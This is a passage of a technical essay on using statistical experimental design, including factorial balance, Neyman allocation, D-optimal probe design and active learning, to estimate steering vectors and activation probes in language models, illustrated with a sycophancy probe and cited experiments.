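for every possible x, where k is the number of columns in X. In the correlated example k = 3. The left side is 2.33 for the kinds of prompt that are common in the set, and 5 for short flattery and long candour. The set therefore has too few of the latter. Adding two short flattering answers and two long candid ones lowers the behaviour factor from 1/6 to 1/12, while adding four prompts in the original proportions would lower it only to 1/9.

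Eight prompts can balance up to seven two-level attributes in this way, but with seven, the behaviour code equals the product of the codes for some pairs of other attributes. For example, if length has a different effect in lists than in prose, that difference can bias the estimate of the behavioural direction.

Blocking deals with attributes that have too many values to cross, such as topic. The researcher groups prompts that share a topic and varies the behaviour within each group. A contrastive pair is a block of two. *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, a study of answer formats by Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), uses pairs from NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviours as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. One pair is about cooking food on a boat, which NormBank labels taboo for the ship's engineer and expected for the chef. Whatever the boat and the cooking add to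 both activations cancels in the difference, so the researcher doesn't have to measure it.

Blocking removes only what the two members of a pair share, so length still needs balancing. The flattering answer should be longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the rest.

### Unequal numbers for unequal variances

Equal class sizes are best when both classes vary equally. Suppose that flattering answers have a total variance of T₊ = 9 over all coordinates and unrelated candid answers have T₋ = 1. The error of the difference of means is

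T₊/n₊ + T₋/n₋, with n₊ + n₋ = N

Moving one prompt from the candid class to the flattering one lowers the first term by about T₊/n₊² and raises the second by about T₋/n₋². At the minimum these are equal, so

n₊/n₋ = √T₊/√T₋ = 3

With 200 prompts, this gives 150 flattering answers and 50 candid ones, and an error of 9/150 + 1/50 = 0.08. With 100 of each, the error is 0.10, and it would take 250 prompts, split equally, to reach 0.08.

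Statisticians call this rule Neyman allocation, after Neyman's 1934 paper on survey sampling, *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Smith had a version of it in 1918. To estimate the slope of a line when the standard deviation changes linearly along the range, she put groups at the two ends, with sizes proportional to the standard deviations there. When the standard deviations are in a ratio of 3 to 1, her formula gives the same 150/50 split. Fienberg and Tanur (1995) describe a bitter dispute over who first proved several basic results in sampling theory.

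The gain is often small. If one class has twice the variance of the other, the optimal split lowers the error by only 3%. The researcher also has to estimate the variances first. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result that estimates from a small pilot sample can make Neyman allocation worse than equal numbers. This risk may be smaller for activations, since T sums the variance over many coordinates and errors in separate coordinates partly cancel. A moderate mistake in the split also does little harm. In the example, a 2 to 1 split gives an error of 0.0825.

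A bigger problem is that T weights every coordinate equally, while steering depends on the coordinates that affect the output. If the two classes vary equally along the gradient g, the 150/50 split gives the steering effect g·v̂ a variance a third higher than an equal split would. Factorial balance avoids this problem because, under the linear model, the variance of g·b̂ is the same factor [(X′X)⁻¹]_bb times a number that doesn't depend on the design. Balancing the attributes is therefore best for every g.

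Researchers who use contrastive pairs can't choose different class sizes, because each pair contributes one prompt to each class, but they benefit from the covariance within pairs. The variance of a paired difference is T₊ + T₋ − 2C, where C is the covariance between the two members, summed over all coordinates. With 100 pairs, the error in the example is (10 − 2C)/100, which is below the best unpaired split's 0.08 if C is greater than 1. C can't exceed √(9 × 1) = 3, so pairing does better when the members' overall correlation, C/3, is above one-third.

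Paired designs still require choosing how many pairs to use for each topic. *TS-Neyman* (2026) gives the general rule, which is to sample each stratum (here a topic) in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. The estimate must then weight each topic's mean by that topic's share of the target population. In the earlier example, users' own work and false statements each made up half of the population, and the right direction was (2, 3). With 30 pairs about users' work and 10 about false statements, the unweighted average would tend towards (3, 2.5) instead.

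### A test of balance with answer letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that factorial balance changes a steering vector. They estimated directions from NormBank questions in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Label and letter were perfectly correlated, so adding pairs could not separate their effects. They used up to 2,048 pairs per direction, which should have left little random error.

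They then kept each direction fixed and reassigned the letters in the test questions. Suppose a vector pushes from "taboo" towards "expected", which has moved from option C to option A. If the vector represents the label, it should favour A; if it represents the letter, it should favour C. With the original letters, steering raised the log-likelihood of the target option relative to the source option by 4.63, averaged over four models. Across the five other assignments, the gain was still 3.00 to 4.13 when measured by the original letters, but only −0.97 to 2.18 when measured by the labels.

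For comparison, the team built a balanced direction by averaging the directions from all six assignments of labels to letters. They rescaled it to the length of the original direction and tested both directions with different letters or numbers and different row orders. The table shows the letter effect minus the label effect, so a negative number means steering mainly followed the label.

| Model | Direction from one assignment | Direction balanced over six |
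|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 |

Before rescaling, the average was about three-quarters as long as the directions that went into it. If those directions had similar lengths, roughly 44% of their squared length depended on the letter assignment and cancelled out.

The balanced direction had a smaller gain than the confounded one on the original test (1.26 against 4.62), but a larger gain when the models answered with the label itself instead of a letter (3.91 against 2.85). A researcher who tested only in the original format would therefore have chosen the confounded direction.

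Even with balancing, steering in Mistral followed the letter slightly more than the label, and the team tested the balanced direction on the same six assignments they had used to build it. Neither direction improved the models' ability to tell apart the two contexts in a pair more than random vectors did. Confounding does not always have this large an effect. On a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, steering followed the label more than the letter under all five reassignments even without balancing, although that experiment used different layers and strengths.

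### When effects don't add

The model H = XB + E assumes that each attribute adds the same vector whatever the other attributes are. Truth directions are a well-studied exception. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, describe two truth directions, a general one, t_G, and one that reverses with negation, t_P. Truth then contributes

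τt_G + τp·t_P

to the activation. The second term is an interaction, because the effect of truth depends on p. If all the prompts are affirmative, p is always 1, the columns for τ and τp are identical, and the estimate is t_G + t_P. A factorial with true and false statements of both kinds separates them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one direction from the affirmative statements and another from the negated ones, then uses their sum for t_G and their difference for t_P.

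This explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards. Along t_G + t_P, a true negated statement scores higher than a false one by

2(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = 2(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

which is negative whenever t_P is the longer vector. Poulis and colleagues found that t_P explained about 38% of truth-related variance at layer 7 and t_G about 10%, which fits the reversal they saw in early layers. In the middle layers t_G took over.

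Detectors built from crossed statements have worked well. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3 32B to statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. The AUROC of t_G was 1.0 on the affirmative and negated statements separately, and 0.94 to 1.00 on other statements in 15 fine-tuned models. Bürger and colleagues' detector reached 95% accuracy on more realistic lies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The two methods fit the direction differently, so the gap doesn't measure the value of crossing alone.

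When effects interact, a balanced factorial estimates the average effect with equal weight on every combination. That may not match the target population. If 90% of the statements there are affirmative, the average effect of truth is

0.9(t_G + t_P) + 0.1(t_G − t_P) = t_G + 0.8t_P

so the researcher should estimate the effect in each combination and weight it by how common that combination is. A detector that has to work on both kinds of statement still needs t_G.

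Researchers can measure how far additivity fails. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) fits one model in which task and token effects add and another with a separate mean for every combination, then compares how much variance each explains. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) runs every combination of three variables and splits the activations into additive terms, two-way interactions and a three-way interaction. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) studied how models represent words and word classes, and found that the interaction's share was below 1% before the first layer but rose to between 5% and 24% in later layers. Most steering vectors come from later layers, so additivity is an approximation to check at the layer where the researcher will steer.

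### Attributes that can't be crossed or coded

Some prompt sets vary the behaviour and its setting together, so their effects can't be separated. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's pairs for formality contrasts a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. If every pair were like this, the estimate would combine formality with the full effects of medium and audience. Adding casual emails and formal text messages would separate formality from medium.

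Other combinations are rare or impossible. Refusals tend to be short, so a balanced design needs long refusals, which the model may seldom write and may be outside the target population. Conciseness can't be independent of length. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) found that its vectors for language, jailbreaking and conciseness were nearly perpendicular, but cautioned that some of the geometry may reflect sequence length. In such cases the researcher has to decide whether length is part of the behaviour. If it is, removing its effect also removes some of what the direction should represent.

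A design can balance only the attributes that researchers have thought of. Randomisation is the classical remedy for the rest. It makes unknown attributes independent of the behaviour on average, so they add random error but no bias. Researchers can randomise topics, templates and answer positions before they write the two versions of a prompt, but not everything that comes with the behaviour itself, such as the vocabulary of praise. Another option is to read the activation before the nuisance appears. When Gao, Peng and colleagues read it at the end of the scenario, before the answer options appeared, the letter effect fell from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability. The label effect also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007, so little useful steering remained.

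### Design theory on models so far

Researchers have tried two parts of design theory on activations, crossing prompts and matching them. They have used other parts to study models for different purposes. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) codes which components a prompt contains as zeros and ones, runs every combination and estimates main effects and interactions, but its response variable is a score for the model's output. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) uses D-optimal designs to explain a model's individual predictions on tabular data with fewer runs.

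Neyman allocation has helped to estimate a language model's accuracy on a benchmark. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) groups questions by a smaller model's uncertainty and samples more from the groups with higher expected variance. This lowered the mean squared error to about 84% of the error from uniform sampling. Sampling equal or proportional numbers of questions from the same groups lowered it to 91%.

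None of these studies used the c criterion or Neyman allocation to choose prompts for a steering vector. The variance formulas should still apply if the wordings are drawn independently, because a mean activation is an ordinary mean. The extra precision could improve steering when a direction is estimated from a few dozen prompts, but it would do little where different prompts need different directions.

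## Optimal design for a fitted probe

To estimate a difference of means, the researcher chooses a prompt's attributes and measures the activation as the response. When fitting a probe, the activation is instead the input and the behaviour label is the response, so the researcher chooses prompts based on where their activations lie.

Optimal design is useful when activations are easy to record but labels are expensive. Suppose a model has written 10,000 answers in ordinary use. Recording an activation takes one pass through the model, but a person has to read each answer to decide whether it flatters the user, and the budget covers only 200 readings. Optimal design can help choose which 200 answers to read. It helps less with contrastive pairs, because the researcher knows every label before running the model.

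### The information in one label

Let h be an activation with an extra 1 at the end, so that the weights w include the probe's constant. The probe's predicted probability of flattery is p = 1/(1 + e^−w·h). If y is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 for a candid one, the log-likelihood of the label is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its gradient with respect to w is (y − p)h. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)hh′, which doesn't contain y. Changing the sign and adding up over the labelled prompts gives the information matrix:

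nM = Σ p(1 − p)hh′

Here n is the number of labels and M is the average information per label. With many labels, the inverse of nM approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. The only difference from the linear model's X′X is the factor p(1 − p), which is the variance of the label. This factor is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. For activations of equal length, a label that the probe can predict with 99% confidence therefore has about 4% of the information of one it gives a 50% probability.

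### The best points on a line

Take the simplest case, in which the direction is already fixed and the researcher only has to turn its score x into a probability. The log-odds are θ₀ + θ₁x, with an unknown intercept and slope. Shift and rescale x so that the log-odds equal x, then put half of the labels at x = c and half at x = −c. Both groups have the same value of p(1 − p), which we can call u, so

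M = u[1 0; 0 c²] and det M = u²c²

The D-optimal design maximises this determinant. Setting the derivative of log u + log c to zero gives c(2p − 1) = 1, where p is the probability at c, so c = 1.5434. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the corresponding probabilities as 0.176 and 0.824.

The table compares this design with other symmetric pairs. A pair with an efficiency of 50% needs twice as many labels as this design for the same precision.

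| Log-odds of the two groups | Predicted probabilities | p(1 − p) | D-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0% |
| ±0.5 | 0.38 and 0.62 | 0.235 | 52% |
| ±1 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.197 | 88% |
| ±1.54 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.145 | 100% |
| ±3 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.045 | 61% |
| ±5 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.007 | 15% |

The most informative prompts fall between the most ambiguous and the clearest. Labelling only prompts with a predicted probability of 0.5 shows where the boundary is but gives no information about the slope, because every prompt has the same score. Very clear prompts have scores spread widely enough to estimate the slope, but almost all of their labels are predictable and so add little information.

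The pool may not contain both kinds of prompt. If every available answer is more likely than not to be flattering, one of the two points should be the least flattering score in the pool, according to a theorem in *Support points of locally optimal designs for nonlinear models with two parameters* (2009).

### Ambiguous prompts and the angle of the probe

The one-dimensional result is about calibrating a score, which differs from estimating a direction because multiplying w by a constant changes the slope but not the direction. Atkinson and Woods give an example with two coordinates, each between −1 and 1, whose sum is the log-odds. The D-optimal design puts 59% of the labels at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where the predicted probability is 0.5. The rest go to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where it is 0.88 and 0.12 respectively.

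Labels at the two ambiguous corners show whether the boundary is tilted. Let s be a prompt's position along the boundary, measured from the centre. If the design balances positive and negative values of s at each probability p, the information about a tilt is the sum of p(1 − p)s². For the same s, prompts at 0.18 and 0.82 give 58% as much information about the tilt as prompts at 0.5. To estimate the angle, a researcher should therefore favour ambiguous prompts that are far apart along the boundary, with a few clearer ones to estimate the length of w. Choosing prompts only because they are ambiguous doesn't guarantee this spread, since two hundred borderline compliments about poems, for example, could all have nearly the same activation.

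### Certifying a design

The equivalence theorem of Kiefer and Wolfowitz also holds for logistic models, with p(1 − p) as an extra factor. A design is D-optimal exactly when

p(1 − p)h′M⁻¹h ≤ k

for every available activation h, where k is the number of weights, including the constant. Equality holds at every point the design uses. In words, the left side is the uncertainty about the log-odds at h, multiplied by the variance of the label there, and no available prompt may exceed k.

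The condition follows from the effect of moving a small share of the labels to h, which changes the log-determinant of M at the rate p(1 − p)h′M⁻¹h − k. If this rate is zero or negative for every h, no move of any size increases the log-determinant, because the log-determinant is concave.

For the pair at ±1.54, k is 2. The left side is 1.72 at x = 0, 1.92 at x = 1, 2 at x = 1.54 and 1.49 at x = 3, and it never exceeds 2. For the pair at ±3, it reaches 5.5 at x = 0, so that design is not optimal and needs labels in the middle. With a finite pool, the researcher can calculate the left side for all 10,000 answers. If the largest value is m, then by concavity the efficiency is at least e^(1 − m/k). If m is 10% above k, the efficiency is therefore at least 90%.

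The check is necessary because the best pair of points may not be the best design. In one case in *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022), a symmetric pair at ±0.768 fails the check. The theorem assumes that the model is correct. Atkinson and Woods warn that a design with only as many points as parameters provides no way to test that assumption. Two groups of answers can't be used to detect curvature in the log-odds between them, so some labels should go to other parts of the pool.

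### Designs for a list of target prompts

D-optimality treats every combination of weights as worth estimating. A researcher who is building a detector may care more about its predictions on a known set of prompts. If h₁, …, h_m are the activations of those targets, the average variance of their predicted log-odds is approximately

(1/(nm)) Σ hₜ′M⁻¹hₜ

A V-optimal design minimises this average over a list, and an I-optimal design minimises it over a region or distribution. Machine-learning researchers call the problem transductive when the learner already has the unlabelled targets. The calculation requires the targets' activations but not their labels, so a sample of the prompts that the detector will monitor is enough.

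Suppose that 90% of the targets are about users' own work and 10% are about false statements. Suppose also that the two topics vary along separate activation coordinates, that each label has the same amount of information, and that the constant is known. The variance for each topic is then proportional to one over its number of labels. With 200 labels:

| Rule | Labels for users' work | Labels for false statements | Average variance, relative units |
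|---|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | 100 | 100 | 0.010 |
| In proportion to the targets | 180 | 20 | 0.010 |
| V-optimal | 150 | 50 | 0.008 |

The V-optimal number of labels for each topic is proportional to the square root of that topic's share. If both topics varied along the same coordinate, labels from either would be equally useful, so the split would not matter.

Real behaviours differ in how much their topics overlap. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes for three behaviours in Gemma 3 27B on one kind of generated conversation and tested them on the other kinds. The AUROC was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions. Within one kind, the probes learned all three quickly, with half of the gain coming from a median of 7 to 11 examples. For instruction-following,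 training on a mixture of kinds took about five times as many examples as training on the same kind as the test conversations, whereas for high-stakes situations it took about the same number. Checkervarty drew the examples at random, so this doesn't test V-optimality, but it suggests that matching labels to the targets matters far more for some behaviours than for others.

A probe can predict precisely even when its weights are estimated imprecisely, so a researcher who wants the direction itself is better served by a design criterion that targets the precision of the weights. In a food-packaging experiment that Yang and colleagues analysed, the A-optimal design estimated the weights of a logistic model with smaller average error than the I-optimal and D-optimal designs at every sample size they considered.

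### The design depends on the probe

The factor p(1 − p) depends on w, which the researcher is trying to estimate. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* notes that the theory supplies the best log-odds, but the researcher needs good initial estimates to find inputs with those log-odds. A design based on a guessed value of w is called locally optimal, because it is optimal only if the guess is right.

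A design based on a bad guess of the slope can be very inefficient. In Atkinson and Woods's one-dimensional example, the best design for a slope of 0.5 has an efficiency of 5.7% when the slope is really 2, because nearly every label is then predictable.

Moderate uncertainty does much less harm. Idais (2026), in *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, guessed that the intercept and slope were both 3, with inputs between 0 and 1. When the true values could be anywhere from 2 to 4, the design for that guess was over 99.99% as efficient as the best design for the range. When they could be anywhere from −2 to 8, it was still 93% as efficient. These figures are averages over ranges centred on the guess, whereas the 5.7% is the efficiency at one slope four times as steep as expected.

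The usual solution is a pilot study. The researcher labels a small random sample, fits a probe, predicts p for the rest of the pool and uses these predictions to choose the next prompts. The later choices depend on the earlier labels, which can bias the estimate. A Bayesian design instead averages the log-determinant over a prior distribution for w, and tends to use more points. For the wide range, Idais found that the best Bayesian design put about 46% of the labels at 0, 27% at 1 and 27% near 0.4. A researcher without a pilot or a useful prior can set w to zero, which makes p equal to 0.5 everywhere and reduces the criterion to the linear one based on X′X. Atkinson and Woods note that this is close to optimal when the effects are small, but the effects are not small for a behaviour that separates cleanly in activation space.

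### More dimensions than labels

Each label adds a rank-one matrix to M. An activation in Gemma 7B has 3,072 coordinates, so the probe has 3,073 weights, including the constant. With 200 labels, the rank of M is at most 200, and its determinant is zero whichever prompts the researcher chooses, so the researcher can't use the D criterion to choose between selections.

A Gaussian prior with variance σ² for each weight solves this formally by adding I/σ² to the information matrix. Call the resulting matrix A. Labelling one more prompt multiplies its determinant by

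1 + p(1 − p)h′A⁻¹h

so a greedy algorithm picks the prompt with the largest p(1 − p)h′A⁻¹h. This is the same quantity as in the equivalence theorem, with the prior included. Before any labelling, it equals σ²p(1 − p)‖h‖², which favours long activations whether or not their length has anything to do with the behaviour. And after 200 labels, there are still at least 2,873 dimensions in which the only information comes from the prior.

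Projecting the activations onto 10 or 20 dimensions before choosing the design makes M invertible with far fewer labels. Researchers usually project onto the principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, but these may not include the contrast that matters. In the flattery example, projecting the eight activations onto their first principal component correctly ranks 15 of the 16 pairings of a flattering and a candid answer, while a probe with both coordinates ranks all 16. The researcher could instead derive the projection from other labelled behaviours or from a pilot, though a small pilot estimates it imprecisely too.

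### Classes that separate perfectly

The flattery example also shows why separable classes cause trouble. With the direction (3, −1) and a boundary at a score of 11, all eight answers are on the correct side, and the closest have log-odds of 1 and −1. Multiplying the weights by 10 changes those log-odds to 10 and −10 and raises the likelihood. Any larger factor raises it further, so no finite w maximises it. Multiplying by 10 also reduces p(1 − p) for the closest answers from 0.197 to 0.00005. In an information matrix computed from such small values, almost no label would appear worth collecting, although the researcher has only eight.

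A penalty on large weights, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior, keeps the estimate finite. The predicted probabilities then depend on the strength of the penalty, and so does the choice of prompts. A researcher should check whether a penalty several times stronger or weaker would lead to similar prompts.

Penalised probes can work with very few labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty from 1 to 10 positive examples. For the five best probes, using all the negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) instead of an equal number raised the AUROC on average by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were only 0.000 and 0.007. So when one class is scarce, researchers should not discard examples of the other to balance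 the design. However, using many negatives, which all came from one source, slightly reduced how well the spam probes transferred to text messages on some measures.

### Choosing comparisons for reward models

The closest tests of this theory in language models come from reward models, which score answers by how much people would prefer them. Developers train these models on human comparisons and then use the scores to train a language model, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

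p = 1/(1 + e^−w·(φ₁ − φ₂))

where φ₁ and φ₂ are the internal features of the two answers. This is a logistic probe whose input is a difference of activations. Its information matrix is the same as before, with φ₁ − φ₂ in place of h.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight ways of choosing which pairs to label. They used embeddings from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and prompts from two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, they did the following:

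1. Draw 500 prompts and form about 20,000 candidate comparisons between answers.
2. Select 125 to 1,000 of these with a given rule, using the current reward model to predict p.
3. Label the selected pairs with an existing reward model, which stands in for people.
4. Retrain a small neural network on all the labels so far, and use its last hidden layer as the features φ.

The rules included the D-optimal criterion, a version of it that counts earlier labels, and a determinant that leaves out p(1 − p). Another rule picked the most ambiguous pairs, with p closest to 0.5, and another picked the clearest, with the largest predicted difference in reward. The two D-optimal rules gave more accurate rankings of answers than the others for the same number of labels, and their results varied less between runs. They also did better with smaller batches. This fits the theory that neither ambiguity nor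 clarity is enough to make a pair informative, but the D-optimal rules also favour varied pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of p.

The features in this experiment changed whenever the network was retrained, whereas a probe reads a frozen model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses a frozen model with a linear reward layer to separate the theory from such changes. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cautions that design methods for reward models often rely on local approximations whose quality researchers have not fully studied. In this respect, the theory fits a probe better than a deep reward model.

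### When D-optimal selection loses to random

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, chose annotators as well as conversations. Their model multiplies the difference in reward by β, the annotator's rationality on the conversation's topic. A pair then has information β²p(1 − p)zz′, where z = φ₁ − φ₂. A large β also makes the answer predictable, which shrinks p(1 − p), so the most rational annotator is not always the most informative. They proved that their sequential rule becomes D-optimal as the number of labels grows, if the reward is linear in the features and the rationalities are known.

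In a simulation with five parameters and 1,000 labels, the average estimation error was 3.30 for random selection, 1.48 for choosing only the conversations and 1.25 for choosing both. These differences are large, but setting every parameter to zero would have done at least as well as the best method on this measure.

They then used real preferences from the PRISM dataset, with 3,072 features from Gemma 7B and 5,000 labels. Each trained reward model picked one of the two to four answers to each question, and the table shows the average score people had given the answers it picked.

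| What the design chose | Batches of 50 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations and annotators | 69.74 | 69.78 |
| Annotators only | 69.33 | 69.11 |
| Conversations only | 68.45 | 68.43 |
| Conversations only, without p(1 − p) | 68.76 | 68.73 |
| Nothing (random selection) | 68.71 | 69.27 |

Choosing both was best, but choosing only the conversations was worse than choosing at random. On nine further benchmark tasks, reward models trained on D-optimal conversations were also usually less accurate than those trained on random ones. With batches of 50, they were less accurate on five tasks and more accurate on four, and with batches of 100 they were less accurate on all nine.

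For behavioural directions, this is the most relevant comparison in the study, since a researcher training a probe usually has one judge or one set of labelling instructions. The number of dimensions may explain why the simulation's gain disappeared. There were only 5,000 labels for 3,072 weights, and selecting by the D criterion spreads those labels across every direction in the feature space, including those unrelated to preferences. Batching may also contribute. Liu and colleagues filled each batch with the pairs that had the highest individual scores, and nearly identical pairs have nearly identical scores, so a batch can contain near-duplicates. In the simulation, increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 raised the generalised variance, which D-optimality minimises, from 5.6 to 9.4 for their full method.

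*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection had little or no benefit over random selection when training models directly on preferences. It tested only one rule, which was based on entropy and simpler than D-optimality, in models with up to 7 billion parameters, and it updated the whole model. The result is therefore weak evidence about D-optimality for a probe, but it is another reason to include random selection as a baseline.

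### Deterministic models and local explanations

In Green LIME, Stadler and colleagues apply the theory to a different kind of fitted direction. LIME explains one prediction of a complex model by sampling inputs around it, running the model on them and fitting a linear approximation, with nearby inputs weighted more heavily. Random sampling wastes runs on inputs so far away that their weight is almost zero. Stadler and colleagues instead searched for a D-optimal set of inputs and stopped when a version of the equivalence condition held to within 0.001.

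Repeating a run of a deterministic model gives the same output, so they added small random shifts to the chosen inputs instead. They tested the method on a polynomial with one input, explaining its value at 11 points using 10 runs for each. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the weighted error was between 0.02% and 21% lower than LIME's at 10 of the points. At the other point, on the edge of the range, it was 35% higher. They set the size of each neighbourhood with a separate procedure that also needs many runs, so the method would save fewer runs overall in practice.

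In a language model, new wordings of a prompt can replace the random shifts. But researchers can't simply write a prompt whose activation lands on a chosen point. They have to search a pool for prompts that come close, and the pool limits what the design can achieve. The response in Green LIME is also a number from the model, so obtaining it is more like measuring how the log-odds of flattery change under steering than like collecting human labels.

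### Designed samples and the difference of means

Choosing prompts by their activations doesn't bias a logistic probe if its model is correct, because the choice leaves the probability of each label given the activation unchanged. It does change the class means. Suppose that flattering and candid answers are equally common and their scores are normally distributed around 1 and −1 with a variance of 1. The log-odds are then 2x, and the D-optimal scores are 0.77 and −0.77. About 82% of the answers labelled flattering come from the upper group and 18% from the lower, so their mean is

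0.82 × 0.77 − 0.18 × 0.77 ≈ 0.5

The mean of the candid answers is −0.5, so the difference of means in the designed sample is 1, compared with 2 in the pool. With several coordinates, the design can also change the angle, because it alters how the activations scatter.

A researcher who wants both a detector and a steering vector should therefore compute the difference of means from a separate random sample. Using the designed probe for steering would avoid the bias, but in experiments by Sadeghi and Becker and by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the directions that separated the classes best were not the ones that steered best. Estimating such a direction more precisely would not make it the best one for steering.

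## Choosing the next prompt from the results so far

With a pilot study, a researcher looks at the results once and then chooses the remaining prompts. In active learning, the researcher looks again after every label or small batch. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, study the common version that starts from a large unlabelled pool. For a flattery probe it works like this:

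1. Label a few answers at random and fit a probe.
2. Score every unlabelled answer for how useful its label would be.
3. Label the answer with the highest score.
4. Refit the probe and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The best-known rules differ only in step 2:

- Uncertainty sampling computes each answer's probability of flattery and picks the one closest to 0.5.
- Committee disagreement fits several probes to different random subsets of the labels and picks the answer on which their predictions differ most.
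- Diversity sampling measures how far each activation is from the nearest labelled one and picks the most distant.

With these invented values, each rule picks a different answer:

| Candidate answer | Probability of flattery from three probes | Distance to nearest labelled answer | Rule that picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint praise for a poem | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | Uncertainty |
| Agreement with a doubtful claim | 0.20, 0.60, 0.90 | 2 | Committee |
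| Lavish praise in a wedding toast | 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 6 | Diversity |

All three probes give the faint praise a probability of about 0.5, so its label would not help to choose between them, but the label for the doubtful claim would. A popular committee rule, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, measures how much a label would help by subtracting the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. That gives 0 bits for the faint praise, 0.27 for the doubtful claim and 0.01 for the toast. Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, notes that active learning in a Bayesian setting amounts to estimating this expected gain in information.

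A stricter version keeps every classifier that is still plausible given the labels so far. The learner requests a label only where two of these classifiers disagree, and elsewhere fills in the label they all predict (Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi, 2019, *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*).

### Which results are expensive

Choosing prompts adaptively is worthwhile only when each result takes a lot of time, compute or money to obtain. Collecting activations takes little compute, so a researcher who has written 100 contrastive pairs and trusts them should run all 100. Selecting 20 would save almost no compute and could bias the estimated direction.

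Human labels and responses that a judge has to score take far more resources to obtain. Steered generation takes a lot of computation because every new vector, layer or strength needs a new set of answers. Robertson and colleagues estimate that their experiments took about 4,000 GPU-hours, including about 3,000 for steered generation, 300 for judging, and about 50 for extracting activations, building vectors and generating the original responses combined. For one trial of a layer and strength in Gemma 3 27B, generating 100 steered answers took four minutes and judging them took another half-minute. At that rate, a 50-trial search for one behaviour would take almost four hours.

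### A direction that turns towards unusual prompts

Suppose that a person has to check whether each contrastive pair really differs in flattery, and the researcher can afford to check 20 pairs out of 100. The pool contains 80 ordinary prompts, with an average activation difference of (1, 0), and 20 emotional ones, in which the user is upset, with an average of (1, 3). If the pool matches the target population, the right direction is

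0.8(1, 0) + 0.2(1, 3) = (1, 0.6)

which is 31 degrees from the first axis. A committee of probes might disagree mostly about the emotional prompts and end up selecting both kinds equally often. The expected difference of means is then

0.5(1, 0) + 0.5(1, 3) = (1, 1.5)

which is at 56 degrees. This 25-degree turn is a population gap, so a larger sample would not remove it.

Importance weighting does correct it. We multiply each difference by its kind's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, which is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for ordinary prompts and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for emotional ones. The weighted average is (1, 0.6) again, but it relies heavily on half of the data. If both kinds vary equally, the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual one is

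1/(0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4²) = 1/1.36 = 74%

so 20 weighted pairs are worth about 15. The table assumes that the differences within each kind have a total variance of 4.

| 20 pairs | Expected direction | Random error | Squared bias | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ordinary, 4 emotional | (1, 0.6) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 10 of each, unweighted | (1, 1.5) | 0.20 | 0.81 | 1.01 |
| 10 of each, weighted | (1, 0.6) | 0.27 | 0 | 0.27 |

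Weighting removes most of the error, but sampling in the right proportions from the start would have been better. An equal split would be best only if the standard deviation of the emotional differences were four times that of the ordinary ones.

More extreme selection is harder to correct. If 95% of the selected prompts were emotional, the weights would be 0.21 for those prompts and 16 for the rest, and the effective sample size would fall to 8%. Yan and colleagues discuss the same problem in classifiers, where rarely selected examples get huge weights and make the estimated loss very noisy. One remedy is clipping, which in their version means dropping examples whose weight exceeds a threshold. This lowers the variance but brings back some bias. They raise the threshold as the sample grows, because variance then matters less.

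Clipping could badly distort the estimated direction. In the example, a threshold of 10 would drop all the ordinary prompts and turn the estimate to (1, 3), at 72 degrees. Capping their weight at 10 instead would give about 41 degrees.

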